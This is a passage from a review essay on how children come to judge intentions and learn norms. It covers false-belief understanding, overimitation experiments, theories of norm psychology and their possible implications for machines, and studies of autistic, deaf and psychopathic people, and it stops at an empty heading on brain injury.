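Jean Piaget noticed in the 1930s that young children thought a boy who broke fifteen cups by accident was naughtier than one who broke a single cup while trying to take some jam. Older children thought the boy taking the jam was naughtier. Psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intent shift. Children's growing theory of mind is an obvious explanation, because it develops around the same age.

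In *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (2013), Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues tested that explanation with 293 children aged four to eight at a Boston science museum. Each child heard about an accident and a failed attempt. In one pair of stories, a boy throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror, while another boy throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the bin. In responses to the first story each child heard, older children condemned accidents much less than younger children did, while about 70 per cent at every age condemned failed attempts. So even four-year-olds could blame someone for a bad intention, but children learned later to excuse someone for a good one.

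The children also judged whether the boy was naughty and whether he deserved punishment. In their first answers about accidents, 34 per cent called him naughty, but 53 per cent would have punished him. Four-year-olds treated the two questions alike, and the difference grew steadily between the ages of five and eight. Children were less likely to punish the boy if they had first considered whether he was naughty (30 per cent, compared with 52 per cent when the punishment question came first). The order had almost no effect on judgments of naughtiness.

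Cushman and colleagues argue that better theory of mind can't fully explain this pattern. Both questions require the child to know what the boy intended, so if that were the only obstacle, children should improve on both at the same time. Instead, they seem to acquire a new concept of wrongness based on what a person meant to do, and only later let it restrain their wish to punish. The argument is reasonable, though the study compared children of different ages and didn't follow the same children over time.

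Another reason to doubt that false-belief understanding drives the whole shift is that children's judgments also change between ages four and eight for accidents that involve no false belief. The boy who misses the bin, for example, just throws badly, and children could excuse him without considering his beliefs.

The shift may also partly reflect how psychologists ask about it. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) retold the stories from two earlier studies to 169 children and adults. With the original question about whether the act was acceptable, even adults judged almost entirely by the outcome. When the researchers reworded the question, children from about five or six gave more weight to the intention. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* considers other factors, including how prominent the story makes the intention and whether the agent seems negligent. For example, a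 child who blames the ball-thrower may think that people shouldn't throw balls near mirrors.

### Slips and mistakes

Some accidents require more reasoning from a child to excuse than others. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) distinguish slips, such as stumbling and breaking something, from mistakes, such as deliberately destroying an object in the belief that it is rubbish. A child can excuse a slip by seeing that the person didn't mean to do what they did. Excusing a mistake takes a further step, because the person did mean to destroy the object, and the child must see that they didn't mean to destroy anything valuable. Five-year-olds in the experiments judged mistakes more harshly than slips, but judged the two alike when the experimenters first got them to consider whether the person had caused the outcome on purpose. So at least some five-year-olds can take the further step but don't take it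 unprompted.

Slips are also easier to recognise. Proft, Waddington and Köymen (2025) showed five-year-olds harmful acts by people who smiled, looked shocked or had no visible expression. In the first of three studies, pairs of children judged that the smiling people had acted on purpose and the shocked people by accident, but they were at chance when there was no expression. Facial expressions can identify a stumble, but they don't help when someone cheerfully tears up another person's drawing, thinking it is their own, because that person looks the same as someone destroying it on purpose.

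An explanation can show children that harm was accidental when the person's behaviour doesn't. In *Five-year-old children value reasons in apologies for belief-based accidents* (Waddington, Proft and colleagues, 2023), 96 children aged four and five saw two girls each tear up a boy's picture. Both girls apologised, but only one gave a reason. In the mistake version, both tore the pictures deliberately and happily, and one explained that she had thought the picture was hers. In the slip version, both gasped, and one explained that she had been trying to see the picture better. Five-year-olds preferred the girl who gave a reason after a mistake but not after a slip, where the gasp had already shown that the harm was accidental. Four-year-olds had no preference in either version.

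The effect was modest and came mostly from one question, about which girl should look after the child's own toy. A comparison of the two versions across all three questions found no reliable difference. The children didn't take a false-belief task in this experiment either, so although it shows that they become sensitive to such excuses at around five, it doesn't show that understanding false beliefs causes this.

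### Influence in both directions

In *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012) interviewed 70 children three times at six-month intervals. The children were between two and a half and just over four years old at the start. They judged hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling, and took five theory-of-mind tasks, including two standard false-belief tasks.

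At the first interview, children said these acts were not OK 93 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time they said the acts would still be wrong if the teacher didn't see. Yet on average they passed only about half the theory-of-mind tasks, and the false-belief tasks are among the harder ones. Many of the children must therefore have condemned hitting without understanding false beliefs, at least as these tasks measure that understanding. Similarly, three-year-olds correct a puppet's mistakes in a game, though many of them probably don't understand false beliefs yet.

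The changes over time are harder to interpret. Children who judged more firmly that the acts would be wrong even without a teacher watching had better theory of mind six months later, in both halves of the year. Smetana and colleagues suggest that trying to understand why people hurt one another may teach children about minds. They cite earlier research in which children had better false-belief understanding if their parents asked them to think about a victim's feelings. In the other direction, children with better theory of mind later saw moral rules as more open to change, and in the first half of the year they came to favour milder punishment.

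Some of these results could be due to chance, because the study had 70 middle-class children and many possible relationships to test. One result reversed between the first half of the year and the second. The analysis controlled for age and earlier scores but not for language, and talkative families might improve both abilities. Other experiments also suggest that moral content affects how well children reason about beliefs, though the effect differs in direction between them. Tsoi (2019), in *False belief understanding for mean versus nice interactions in children and adults*, reports that preschoolers do better when the interaction is mean. In Ochoa and colleagues' second experiment, children were right about Bobby's belief more often when he meant well.

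### Executive function and training

Executive function is the set of abilities people use to control their own thinking, including inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a tempting response. A child needs inhibitory control in the Maxi task to avoid answering with the chocolate's real location. Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, propose that excusing an accident requires it too. In their account, seeing a victim suffer immediately makes the observer feel negatively about whoever caused it. The observer then uses theory of mind to recognize that the person meant no harm, but has to suppress the first reaction for this to affect the judgment. A failed attempt to hurt someone leaves no victim and so creates no such conflict, which would explain why Cushman and colleagues found so little change with age in judgments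 of attempts. The account also offers another explanation of why children who pass false-belief tasks are more forgiving. They may just be better at holding back their first answer in both tests.

Gvozdic, Moutier and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training*. Children aged five to eight judged cartoons in which a man on a swing hit a passer-by on purpose, hit him by accident, or was merely nearby when the passer-by fell. They next discussed a story about a boy who trips while throwing a ball and hits his friend on the head. One group heard that people might answer differently about whether the boy was mean. A second group also heard repeated reminders to consider what the boy had wanted to do. A third group heard those reminders along with warnings about the "trap" of looking only at the injury. When the children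 judged the cartoons again, only the third group gave intentions relatively more weight than before.

This is some evidence that holding back a first reaction helps children use what they already know about intentions. It is weaker than it looks, because Gvozdic and colleagues left out 29 of the 102 children, who didn't complete the training successfully. Two of these were in the first group, 12 in the second and 15 in the third, so the remaining children may have differed between groups. Each group ended up with only 24 children, and the third group's final preference for intentions over outcomes was not statistically significant. The children also judged the cartoons again straight after the lesson, so we don't know how long any change lasted.

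The training also didn't teach anyone to understand false beliefs, so it can't show whether that understanding makes children more forgiving. In a related experiment by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues, *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), three-year-olds who had not been deceiving their opponent in a hiding game began to do so after training about mental states. Understanding beliefs made them better at influencing what someone else believed, but not more honest.

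Inhibitory control may also help explain why children pass false-belief tasks at four or five but often don't judge mistakes as adults do until seven or later. If so, children have the capacity to understand false beliefs before they can use it reliably in moral judgment. This fits the finding that children's judgments improved when Ochoa and colleagues simplified their story and when Proft and Rakoczy added a prompt. But simplifying the story did not improve children's decisions about punishment, as Cushman and colleagues' account would predict. And if Fabricius is right that children don't really understand false belief until six or seven, much of the delay disappears. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. A similar delay occurs outside morality. Children of four and five may know that someone wrongly expects a favourite food in a box,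 but still predict that she will be sad when she sees the box.

### The dispute about infants

Some psychologists think children understand false beliefs years before they can pass the Maxi task. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when an adult searched for a toy somewhere other than where she falsely believed it was. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) describe an experiment in which a toy disappears while an adult is distracted by a telephone. Before she searched for it, most two-year-olds looked towards the place where she wrongly thought it was. In a later review, *Early False-Belief Understanding*, Scott and Baillargeon trace the ability back to the first year of life. But several laboratories have since repeated experiments of this kind without getting the original results.

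The evidence for moral evaluation in infancy has also come into doubt. *Development of Moral Cognition* (Forbes, Kaufman and Killen, 2024) recounts that Kiley Hamlin and colleagues found in 2007 that infants of six and ten months preferred to reach for a character who had helped another over one who had hindered it. Hamlin later reported that eight-month-olds preferred characters who tried to help, even if they failed. Then 37 laboratories, in a project led by Kelsey Lucca, repeated the helper and hinderer experiment with 567 infants. About 49 per cent chose the helper, as expected if infants had no preference.

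The failed replication is much stronger evidence than the small original studies, and it casts doubt on later work that assumes the preference exists. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) found that toddlers preferred an agent who tried to give someone access to a toy, even though a false belief led it to open the wrong container. The failed replication doesn't refute this finding, which concerns older children and a different situation, but the finding would need a large replication of its own before other work could rely on it heavily.

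Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, accept the infant results. In their view, children care about intentions from the start, and preschoolers only seem not to because their executive function is immature. Without a reliable preference in infancy, the first half of the U-shaped curve is in doubt. The evidence that preschoolers can use intentions in simple cases doesn't depend on that preference, and neither does the evidence of early concern for others. For example, Forbes and colleagues describe 18-month-olds who showed concern for someone who had been harmed, even when the victim's face was neutral.

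If infants do represent false beliefs, three-year-olds who learn rules but fail the Maxi task would no longer be evidence that children can learn rules without understanding false beliefs, because they might understand more than they can express. The link between passing the task and forgiving would also need a different explanation, perhaps that children learn to use in conversation what they had long understood.

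### Which moral judgments depend on false belief

On present evidence, children need to understand false beliefs, or at least recognise ignorance, to judge the intentions of people whose mistakes lead to results they didn't intend. Such judgments are a fairly narrow part of applying norms. Children who still fail false-belief tasks can condemn hitting and hold a plain bad intention against someone. Even for mistakes, the evidence is mostly correlational and doesn't establish that understanding false beliefs or ignorance is necessary for human development. This understanding is clearly not sufficient, because many children who understand the mistake still punish the person who made it.

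## Experiments with children: imitation and the learning of norms

Three-year-olds who would misjudge an honest mistake can still tell a puppet that it is playing a game wrongly. They learned the rule by watching somebody, so imitation may help explain how they learned it, although copying an action isn't the same as learning a rule. Psychologists also disagree about why children copy actions that visibly have no effect.

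### Why children copy useless actions

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that children misunderstand how an unfamiliar object works because, when an adult deliberately does something to it, they automatically assume that every step helps to produce the result. To test this, they tried to train 63 children aged three to five out of copying. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised the children for spotting which steps were "silly". He then got a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again with a pointless step, and left the children alone to get it out however they wanted. They performed the pointless step far more often than children who had the same training but hadn't seen him open the object. Those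 who had been best at spotting silly steps copied just as much as the others.

Some children were told that the study was over and then asked, as a favour to a busy adult, to check whether the turtles were back in place. They still performed the pointless steps more often than children who had never seen them. Another 29 children were told beforehand to watch for anything "silly and extra" and leave it out. They showed no reliable drop in copying, though a moderate drop could go undetected in a group that small.

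The best evidence that children's beliefs about causes affect what they imitate came from an experiment using an object in two halves. An adult did something pointless to one half and took a toy turtle out of the other. Children often copied the pointless action when a connector joined the halves, but when there was a gap between them, they performed it about as rarely as children who had seen no demonstration. If children copied only to be sociable, they should have copied the action in both cases.

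Mistaken beliefs about causes can't explain all over-imitation, however. *Over-imitation*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes children who copied useless actions even when the adult performed them after achieving the goal. In a study of five- to eight-year-olds with simple, familiar objects, copying increased with age, and those who copied an action were more likely to call it silly. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that faithful copying appears between 18 months and three years and keeps increasing into adulthood. If faithful copying were only a mistake about how things work, people should grow out of it.

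In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked young children directly what they were going to do with the object, and why. Hoehl and colleagues report that most children planned to perform the useless action as well as the useful one. They could explain what the useful action was for, but many had no idea why they should perform the useless one. Kenward and colleagues suggested that the children thought they ought to do it without knowing what sort of "ought" it was. The answers are also consistent with a vague belief about causes that the children couldn't put into words.

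Children may also copy people to get on with them. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, children watched two adults open a container, one of whom added useless steps. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children added the steps only when the adult who had used them stayed. They had just seen the container opened without the extra steps, so a mistaken belief that the steps were necessary is an unlikely explanation. But a wish to be liked may have more influence on which method children copy than on whether they copy at all. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind people equally, and preferred to copy the kind ones only once they knew that the task had more than one solution.

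Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, pointed out that seeing children copy a useless action can't show why they do it, because all these explanations predict the copying. The explanations differ over how a child will react when someone else leaves the action out. A child who thought the action was needed to ring a bell has no reason to object once the bell rings without it. A child who copies to be like the adult has no obvious reason to demand the same of a puppet. But a child who thinks the action is part of doing the thing properly should object, whether or not the bell rings.

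Keupp and colleagues tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games, each with a useless step that an adult performed on a separate piece of equipment. With some children, the adult emphasised the method by first showing that the bell could ring and then demonstrating the whole sequence under an invented name such as "daxing". With the others, she emphasised the result by talking about ringing the bells. Children in both groups often copied the useless step. When a puppet played, they protested only if it left the step out, and more so when the adult had emphasised the method. Children in the method group also said, when asked, that the puppet had made a mistake.

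The protests are good evidence that many of the children had learned a rule. They don't show that all the copying was due to a rule, because children who heard about the result also copied often but protested less. The explanations are compatible, as Keupp and colleagues acknowledge, and a child might copy for different reasons on different occasions. Whiten and colleagues discuss a looser version of the causal explanation, in which people at first copy everything, assuming that each step is needed even if they don't know why, and later drop the steps that prove useless.

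### When copying does harm

If children copy because they have inferred a rule, they should copy less when a more important rule conflicts with it. Keupp, Behne, Rakoczy and two colleagues tested this in 2016, in an experiment that Hoehl and colleagues describe. In some conditions, performing the useless action made the experimenter lose something valuable, and in others it did not. The children also saw the actions presented either as a conventional activity or as a way of getting a result. When the experimenter lost nothing, children copied the useless action more if it belonged to a conventional activity. When the experimenter lost something, they copied it less under both presentations. The loss also changed how they responded to a puppet, both when the puppet left out the action and when it performed it.

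So these children weren't copying automatically. They seem to have weighed following the way the activity is done against the harm that would cause. A child who believed the useless action was necessary could have spared the experimenter's property only by giving up the result. A desire for the experimenter's approval could explain the drop in copying, but it explains less well why the children also held a puppet to the same standard.

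Whether children copy an action may also depend on who loses by it. Lyons and others had children race an orangutan puppet to get a reward, and the children kept performing useless actions even though this made them lose repeatedly. Perhaps children will accept a loss to themselves, but not to somebody else, in order to do something properly. If so, concern for others would help them decide which actions to copy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

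### From a single action to a rule

In the experiments on copying, an adult usually shows the child what to do, but children also infer rules when nobody is teaching them. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe a 2016 experiment in which three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something odd with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied the action and protested when somebody else later used the objects differently. They did not infer a rule if the stranger had marked the action as an accident.

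The children hadn't seen anyone approve or disapprove of any way of treating the shell, so they can't have learned this particular rule from sanctions. They may still have learned from earlier sanctions that there are usually rules to find. Copying alone doesn't explain their behaviour either, because they applied the rule to another person. Schmidt and Rakoczy call the tendency "promiscuous normativity" and suggest that it lets children pick up a culture's many practices quickly. But it also leads them to infer rules that don't exist, as they did here, since nobody in their community minds what happens to a broken snail shell.

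Children don't treat every action as a rule for everybody, though. Three-year-olds object to a wrong move when the puppet is playing the game, but not when it has announced that it is doing something else. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, three-year-olds enforced a new game rule only if everyone involved had accepted it. Even a majority of 90 per cent wasn't enough. This is odd, because children can infer a norm from watching one stranger push a shell. Perhaps young children assume that a deliberate action follows a rule until something clearly suggests otherwise, such as an open objection or an "oops".

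### Moral and conventional rules

Copying would give a child little help in telling moral rules from conventional ones. Other children usually don't hit anyone or wear pyjamas to school, and a child who copied them would do neither, without knowing that only the rule about pyjamas depends on authority. Yet preschoolers make this distinction in interviews with Turiel, Smetana and others.

Children's protests follow a similar pattern to their interview answers, which is useful because interviews mainly show what children know about familiar rules. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, by the age of three children object when somebody destroys or steals another person's property, even though they lose nothing themselves. They criticise members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking an arbitrary game rule, but they apply moral rules to both alike. They also pay more attention to intentions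 in moral cases. Children didn't protest against a person who had been forced to do harm, but they often still corrected a person forced to break a rule about sorting objects.

The comparison between groups does not settle whether children see moral rules as different. Children also hold insiders and outsiders equally to standards of practical good sense that have nothing to do with morality, such as using a pen that works if you want to draw. So they may be separating arbitrary rules from rules with an evident point, and may group hitting with using a broken pen because both have obviously bad results. Their response to people who had no choice is better evidence that they see moral rules as different.

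### What children use before they understand false beliefs

These abilities appear in a fairly clear order. During their second year, children begin to hold another person to an agreement about how to use an object, though perhaps without seeing that the same rule applies to everyone. By three, they enforce game rules and object to theft. Most don't pass the Maxi false-belief task until at least a year later. Unless infants already understand false beliefs, as some disputed findings suggest, children learn and apply many norms before they have this ability.

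A simpler understanding of goals and intentions is enough for most of what the three-year-olds did. A child has to tell a deliberate action from an accident to judge whether the stranger's treatment of the shell sets a rule, and has to know which game the puppet means to play to judge whether it has broken one. Neither judgment requires the child to recognise that someone holds a false belief.

Three-year-olds can recognise some mismatches between words and the world. In an experiment by Rakoczy and Tomasello, somebody described what another person was doing or told that person what to do. Children corrected speakers who made false comments and people who ignored instructions. They understood that a description should fit the action and that an action should fit an instruction, but they only had to compare the words with what they saw, without considering what the speaker believed. A later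 experiment required children to consider what the speaker could know. A person claimed to know where an object was without having seen somebody hide it, and only the older preschoolers reliably rejected such claims when they were incorrect. Children may therefore need a better understanding of what people know and believe before they can learn some norms.

Michael Tomasello, Rakoczy and others think that children also need shared intentions, which they begin to form in their second year by playing and solving problems with other people. When two people build a tower together, each has a role and can see when the other fails to do theirs. On this account, the pair's shared standard gradually becomes a standard for "us", and later for anyone. The finding that three-year-olds care whether everyone agreed to a rule fits this account well.

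The shell experiment fits it less well, because the children and the stranger did nothing together. Similarly, Hoehl found that five-year-olds copied useless actions about as often from an adult who had never spoken to or looked at them as from a friendly one. Children can therefore infer a particular rule without a joint activity. But they might have needed joint activities earlier to learn what a rule is, and experiments on children who already know this can't rule that out.

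### Do people have a special capacity for norms?

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people inherit two mechanisms that evolved specifically for norms. One detects behaviour that indicates a norm and works out what the norm requires. The other stores the norm and makes people want to comply with it and punish those who break it. On this view, a child learns particular norms from others, such as whether to wear a hat, but inherits the ability to learn and care about them.

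Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, summarises their case before rejecting it. Every known society has norms, and norms regulate matters such as food and sex that affect how many descendants people leave. Children acquire norms early and don't need to be taught to enforce them. Adults cooperate in laboratory games, and pay to punish those who don't, even when the players are anonymous and will never play together again. The experiments on protest add to the argument from early development, because a three-year-old who infers a rule from how a stranger handles a snail shell looks very much as if they are equipped to expect rules.

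Heyes argues that none of this requires specialised mechanisms. Societies with similar problems of cooperation could each have developed norms independently. Reading is important too, like norms, but it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early development is evidence of inheritance only if children have had too little opportunity to learn, and adults unintentionally give them a lot of information, for example when they comment on the characters in a picture book. Even a motive that seems to need no reward can be learned. If adults smile whenever a child stands up to greet them, the child may come to enjoy standing up for its own sake. People outside the laboratory seldom pay to punish strangers when nobody is watching, so the punishment games may partly measure a wish to impress the experimenter.

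Heyes also presents evidence against a mechanism dedicated to norms. When children aged four to thirteen were told that most members of a group listen to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some explained that this was "not allowed". Adults also confuse what is common with what is right. Heyes thinks a mechanism designed to detect what people require shouldn't be so easily influenced by what they merely tend to do. In other experiments, when people discovered that others disagreed with their judgement of a face or a piece of music, this activated brain areas that also process punishments such as electric shocks. This suggests that learning about norms uses general reward learning, but it doesn't rule out specialised mechanisms that use the same signals.

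Children's confusion of what is common with what is right could support either theory. Schmidt and Rakoczy interpret similar findings as a sign that children are eager to find norms, and a nativist could add that overlooking a rule used to harm people more than imagining one. Heyes anticipates this reply and objects that it explains nothing until someone specifies when such mistakes would have been useful. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the finding favor either theory.

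Heyes's own theory doesn't easily explain how three-year-olds enforce norms. She proposes that early enforcement depends on general processes found in many animals, and that much of it may just be unfriendliness towards behaviour that is unpleasant because it is unfamiliar. On her account, thinking about norms as rules develops later, mostly through conversation, and becomes increasingly influential in middle childhood. But children in the daxing experiment saw the adult lift the board whether or not she treated this as a mistake, so familiarity can't easily explain why they objected to it mainly when she had. They also stated the rule aloud, years before middle childhood.

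This is a problem for Heyes's timetable more than for her claim about where normative thinking comes from. A three-year-old has already heard a lot of talk about what is allowed and could have learned from it sooner than Heyes supposes. She also cites statistical models by Shaun Nichols and colleagues in which a general-purpose learner that already has concepts such as agent and intention comes to treat moral and conventional violations differently. The models show that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way. Heyes proposes to settle the question by comparing how normative abilities develop in children with different opportunities to learn them. Evidence that the abilities vary with what adults say and do would favour learning, while finding them in children who have had too little information to learn them would favour inheritance.

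Tomasello's position lies between these two. He gives evolution an important role, but in his theory children construct norms from shared activities rather than inheriting a device for acquiring them.

All three theories are about human development, so none implies that a machine must learn norms in the same way, but each suggests a different way it might fall short. If Sripada and Stich are right, people inherit the motivation to comply with norms, so a machine might learn from examples which actions a community permits but would need another source of motivation. If Tomasello is right, a system that has only observed people lacks the experience of doing things with them, and may treat a norm as a fact about their behaviour rather than something it shares with them. Heyes's theory is the most encouraging for a machine trained on text, since it attributes norm learning mostly to general learning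 and conversation, and text is full of comments about what people ought to do. But in her theory, children follow and enforce norms before they discuss them, so a machine that starts with the discussion might learn to talk about norms without acquiring the habits that children form first.

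## Natural variation among people: when one capacity is absent, late or weighted differently

Children usually start passing false-belief tasks in the same years that they gain vocabulary, self-control and experience of being told off, so comparing younger and older children can't easily show which of these changes matters for learning values. In some people, though, one capacity develops late or differently while most others develop as usual, which makes them good candidates for studying dissociations. But researchers can't assign people to these groups, and groups that differ in one capacity usually differ in other ways too.

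### Autism and basic moral judgment

In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith told the story of Sally and Anne to 20 autistic children, and 16 of them said that Sally would look for her marble where it really was instead of where she had left it. Of 27 typically developing children, 23 gave the right answer, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. The children with Down's syndrome scored lower than the autistic children on tests of general ability, so a general difficulty with learning can't explain the result. But four of the autistic children passed, and many autistic people pass such tasks when they are older.

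In 1992, Leslie and Laila Thaiss tested whether the difficulty was with beliefs in particular or with any out-of-date representation. They used Debbie Zaitchik's photograph version of the story, known as the false-photograph task. The autistic children mostly answered correctly about the photograph and incorrectly about the belief, while typically developing four-year-olds found the photograph harder, if anything. The control is imperfect because an old photograph correctly shows what was there when it was taken, whereas Sally is mistaken about the present. The autistic children may therefore have had trouble with anything that misrepresents the present, such as a signpost pointing the wrong way, and not with minds in particular.

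James Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children drew the moral/conventional distinction, separating acts like hitting from breaches of school rules, even if they failed false-belief tasks. This suggests that children can learn what is wrong without first understanding false beliefs. Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia in 2006 told autistic children about a "cry baby", who cries for no good reason, for instance because another child is eating his own biscuit. The children generally didn't blame the child with the biscuit, so they weren't just condemning whatever made somebody cry. *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011) concludes from these two studies that autistic people have the same basic understanding of right and wrong as others.

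Margoni and Surian (2016) suggest in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* that, because the person who means harm also does harm in most stories of this kind, a child could give the right answers by attending to consequences and ignoring intentions. If they are right, a child could learn to apply many moral norms without understanding false beliefs, so their explanation doesn't support the claim that learning moral norms requires that understanding.

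Blair's result is better evidence than the finding that three-year-olds correct puppets, because he gave the same children both kinds of test. But the children he tested, like the three-year-olds, may have understood wants and plain intentions well enough.

### Autism and accidental harm

Autistic people should find honest mistakes harder to judge if excusing a mistake depends on representing beliefs. Moran and colleagues tested 13 autistic adults with an average IQ of 120, who did about as well as a comparison group on short stories about false beliefs and out-of-date photographs. Participants then read 24 stories in which somebody either caused a death or did no harm, while believing the action was either harmful or harmless, and rated how permissible each action was.

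The autistic adults judged fatal accidents more harshly than the comparison group did, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how they judged deliberate killings, failed attempts or harmless acts. The comparison group judged a failed attempt to kill as clearly worse than a fatal accident. The autistic group leaned the same way, but the difference between their two judgments was not reliable.

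An adult can therefore know what somebody believed and give it less weight than most people do, like the five-year-olds who understand that someone made a mistake and still want to punish them. Moran and colleagues suggest that excusing an accident takes an especially robust grasp of the other person's belief, because it has to compete with the vivid fact that someone died. They leave open whether autistic people develop this grasp more slowly or learn to pass false-belief tasks by a different method that doesn't help with moral judgment. A cartoon experiment that Buon and colleagues describe supports the idea that knowing the intention isn't enough. Autistic participants identified intentions less often than others did, but even when they reported them correctly, they judged accidents more severely.

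Another possible explanation, unrelated to reading minds, is that autistic participants expected more caution of people. In one story, a character in an unfamiliar chemical factory assumes a white powder is sugar, and a reader could fairly call that careless. The ratings can't separate this expectation from giving the character's belief too little weight. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that the stories have no correct answers, and typical adults also vary in how much they blame people for accidents.

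The finding is also an average over a very varied group. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* lists several studies in which autistic people judged accidents more harshly, and one that suggests the opposite. In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022) object to treating every small difference as a deficit. They worked with autistic people to design their study of 25 autistic and 23 other children. Their objection seems right here, because someone who thinks a fatal mistake deserves more blame than most people would give it may have learned the norm well but disagree about how to apply it.

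### Growing up without a shared language

Autism affects communication from early in life, so it can't show what happens when only access to language is missing. Deaf children are closer to that case, since more than nine in ten have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and few of those parents ever become fluent. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children who learn language late also come to understand false beliefs late, even when the task requires hardly any words. Vocabulary predicted how well they did, and so did understanding true sentences that contain a false statement, such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" when the marble is somewhere else.

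Deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when a newly expanded special school in Managua brought many of them together and the pupils began to create one. The first pupils' version was rudimentary, and younger children who joined later developed it further. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. The older signers, who had grown up with the early version, had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and generally failed a false-belief task that used few words. Those who learned more of these signs during the study got better at the task. They had already spent decades among other people, so social experience alone had not been enough for them to pass it.

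Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, compared four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned an established language with six of the first signers from Managua and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling. Each of the four had invented gestures, called homesign, to communicate with hearing relatives. The homesigners could identify what another person saw from the other side of a table and how an object looked from there. They also did as well as the other groups on the false-photograph task. But they did worse than both groups on false-belief tasks, though not everyone in those groups passed.

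The homesigners and the Spanish speakers both averaged about half a year of schooling or less, so school can't easily explain the difference between them. Language is the likelier cause, but a comparison with only four homesigners can't rule out many others. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study that fits the language explanation less well. On tests of sarcasm, bluffing and beliefs about beliefs, a small group who had signed from birth did no better than other deaf young adults. However, the tests were probably in writing, which may have put all the deaf participants at a disadvantage.

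Gagne and Coppola report that the homesigners showed no sign of social impairment and dealt readily with family, friends and strangers. It would be hard to do that for thirty years without learning many local rules about property, greetings or taking turns. That would be a striking dissociation in adults with a full life of social experience. But neither Nicaraguan study tested the participants' moral judgments, so we don't know which norms they learned, or whether they excuse mistakes or apply norms to new cases.

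The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* warns against treating deaf late signers and autistic people as alike just because both may fail the same test. It argues that false-belief tasks rely on language and that theory of mind as a whole is more deeply affected in autism. If so, the homesigners may understand a great deal about what people want and intend, and we can learn little from a failed test about how much of that understanding helped them learn norms.

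### Knowing without caring

Psychopathy is the best-known test of whether learning values depends on concern for others. It is a personality disorder marked by reduced empathy, reduced guilt and a lack of attachment to other people. Buon and colleagues report that people with psychopathy have weaker physical reactions to other people's distress. They seem to do as well as others on tests of theory of mind and self-control when the material isn't emotional.

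Blair suspected that children learn to see hitting as a special kind of wrong because a victim's distress upsets them. If so, psychopathic adults should treat hitting like a breach of etiquette. In 1995 he asked ten psychopathic offenders and ten others Elliot Turiel's questions about both kinds of act. The psychopathic offenders did treat the two alike, but Blair had expected them to say that both would be acceptable without a rule, and they said that both would still be wrong. He suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned society's rules, perhaps in the hope of release. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the others when they explained their answers.

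In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the incentive for prisoners to call every act wrong in order to look reformed. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did no worse than those with low scores, although some components of the score were related to poorer performance. This larger study gives good reason to doubt Blair's original finding.

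In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, along with other offenders and people with no criminal record. The groups judged the dilemmas in much the same way. The paper's title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, sums up the usual interpretation, but the experiment tested only whether psychopaths know right from wrong. The researchers inferred the lack of caring from the diagnosis and what the offenders had done. The offenders without psychopathy had committed crimes too, so a criminal record can't by itself show that somebody isn't moved by moral norms.

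These studies make it unlikely that someone needs a typical level of concern to apply common moral norms, at least on a questionnaire. They don't show that a person with no concern could learn them, because psychopathy is a matter of degree. Concern also seems to affect some verdicts. In one experiment that Buon and colleagues review, people with psychopathy were more likely than others to call accidental harm permissible, perhaps because the victim's suffering weighed less with them. They judged failed attempts to harm as others did. Buon and colleagues had predicted that they would be lenient about these too. They suggest that people with psychopathy may judge such attempts by an abstract rule against trying to hurt people.

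Autism shows nearly the opposite pattern to psychopathy. Buon and colleagues cite evidence that autistic people's bodies react typically to others' suffering, and autistic adults judge accidental harm more harshly than most people, while psychopathic adults judge it more leniently. Someone who is upset by harm but struggles to work out other people's beliefs may care a great deal about treating people well and still misread a situation, while someone with the reverse profile can predict what others will resent without being much troubled by it.

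### Early and late injury to the brain

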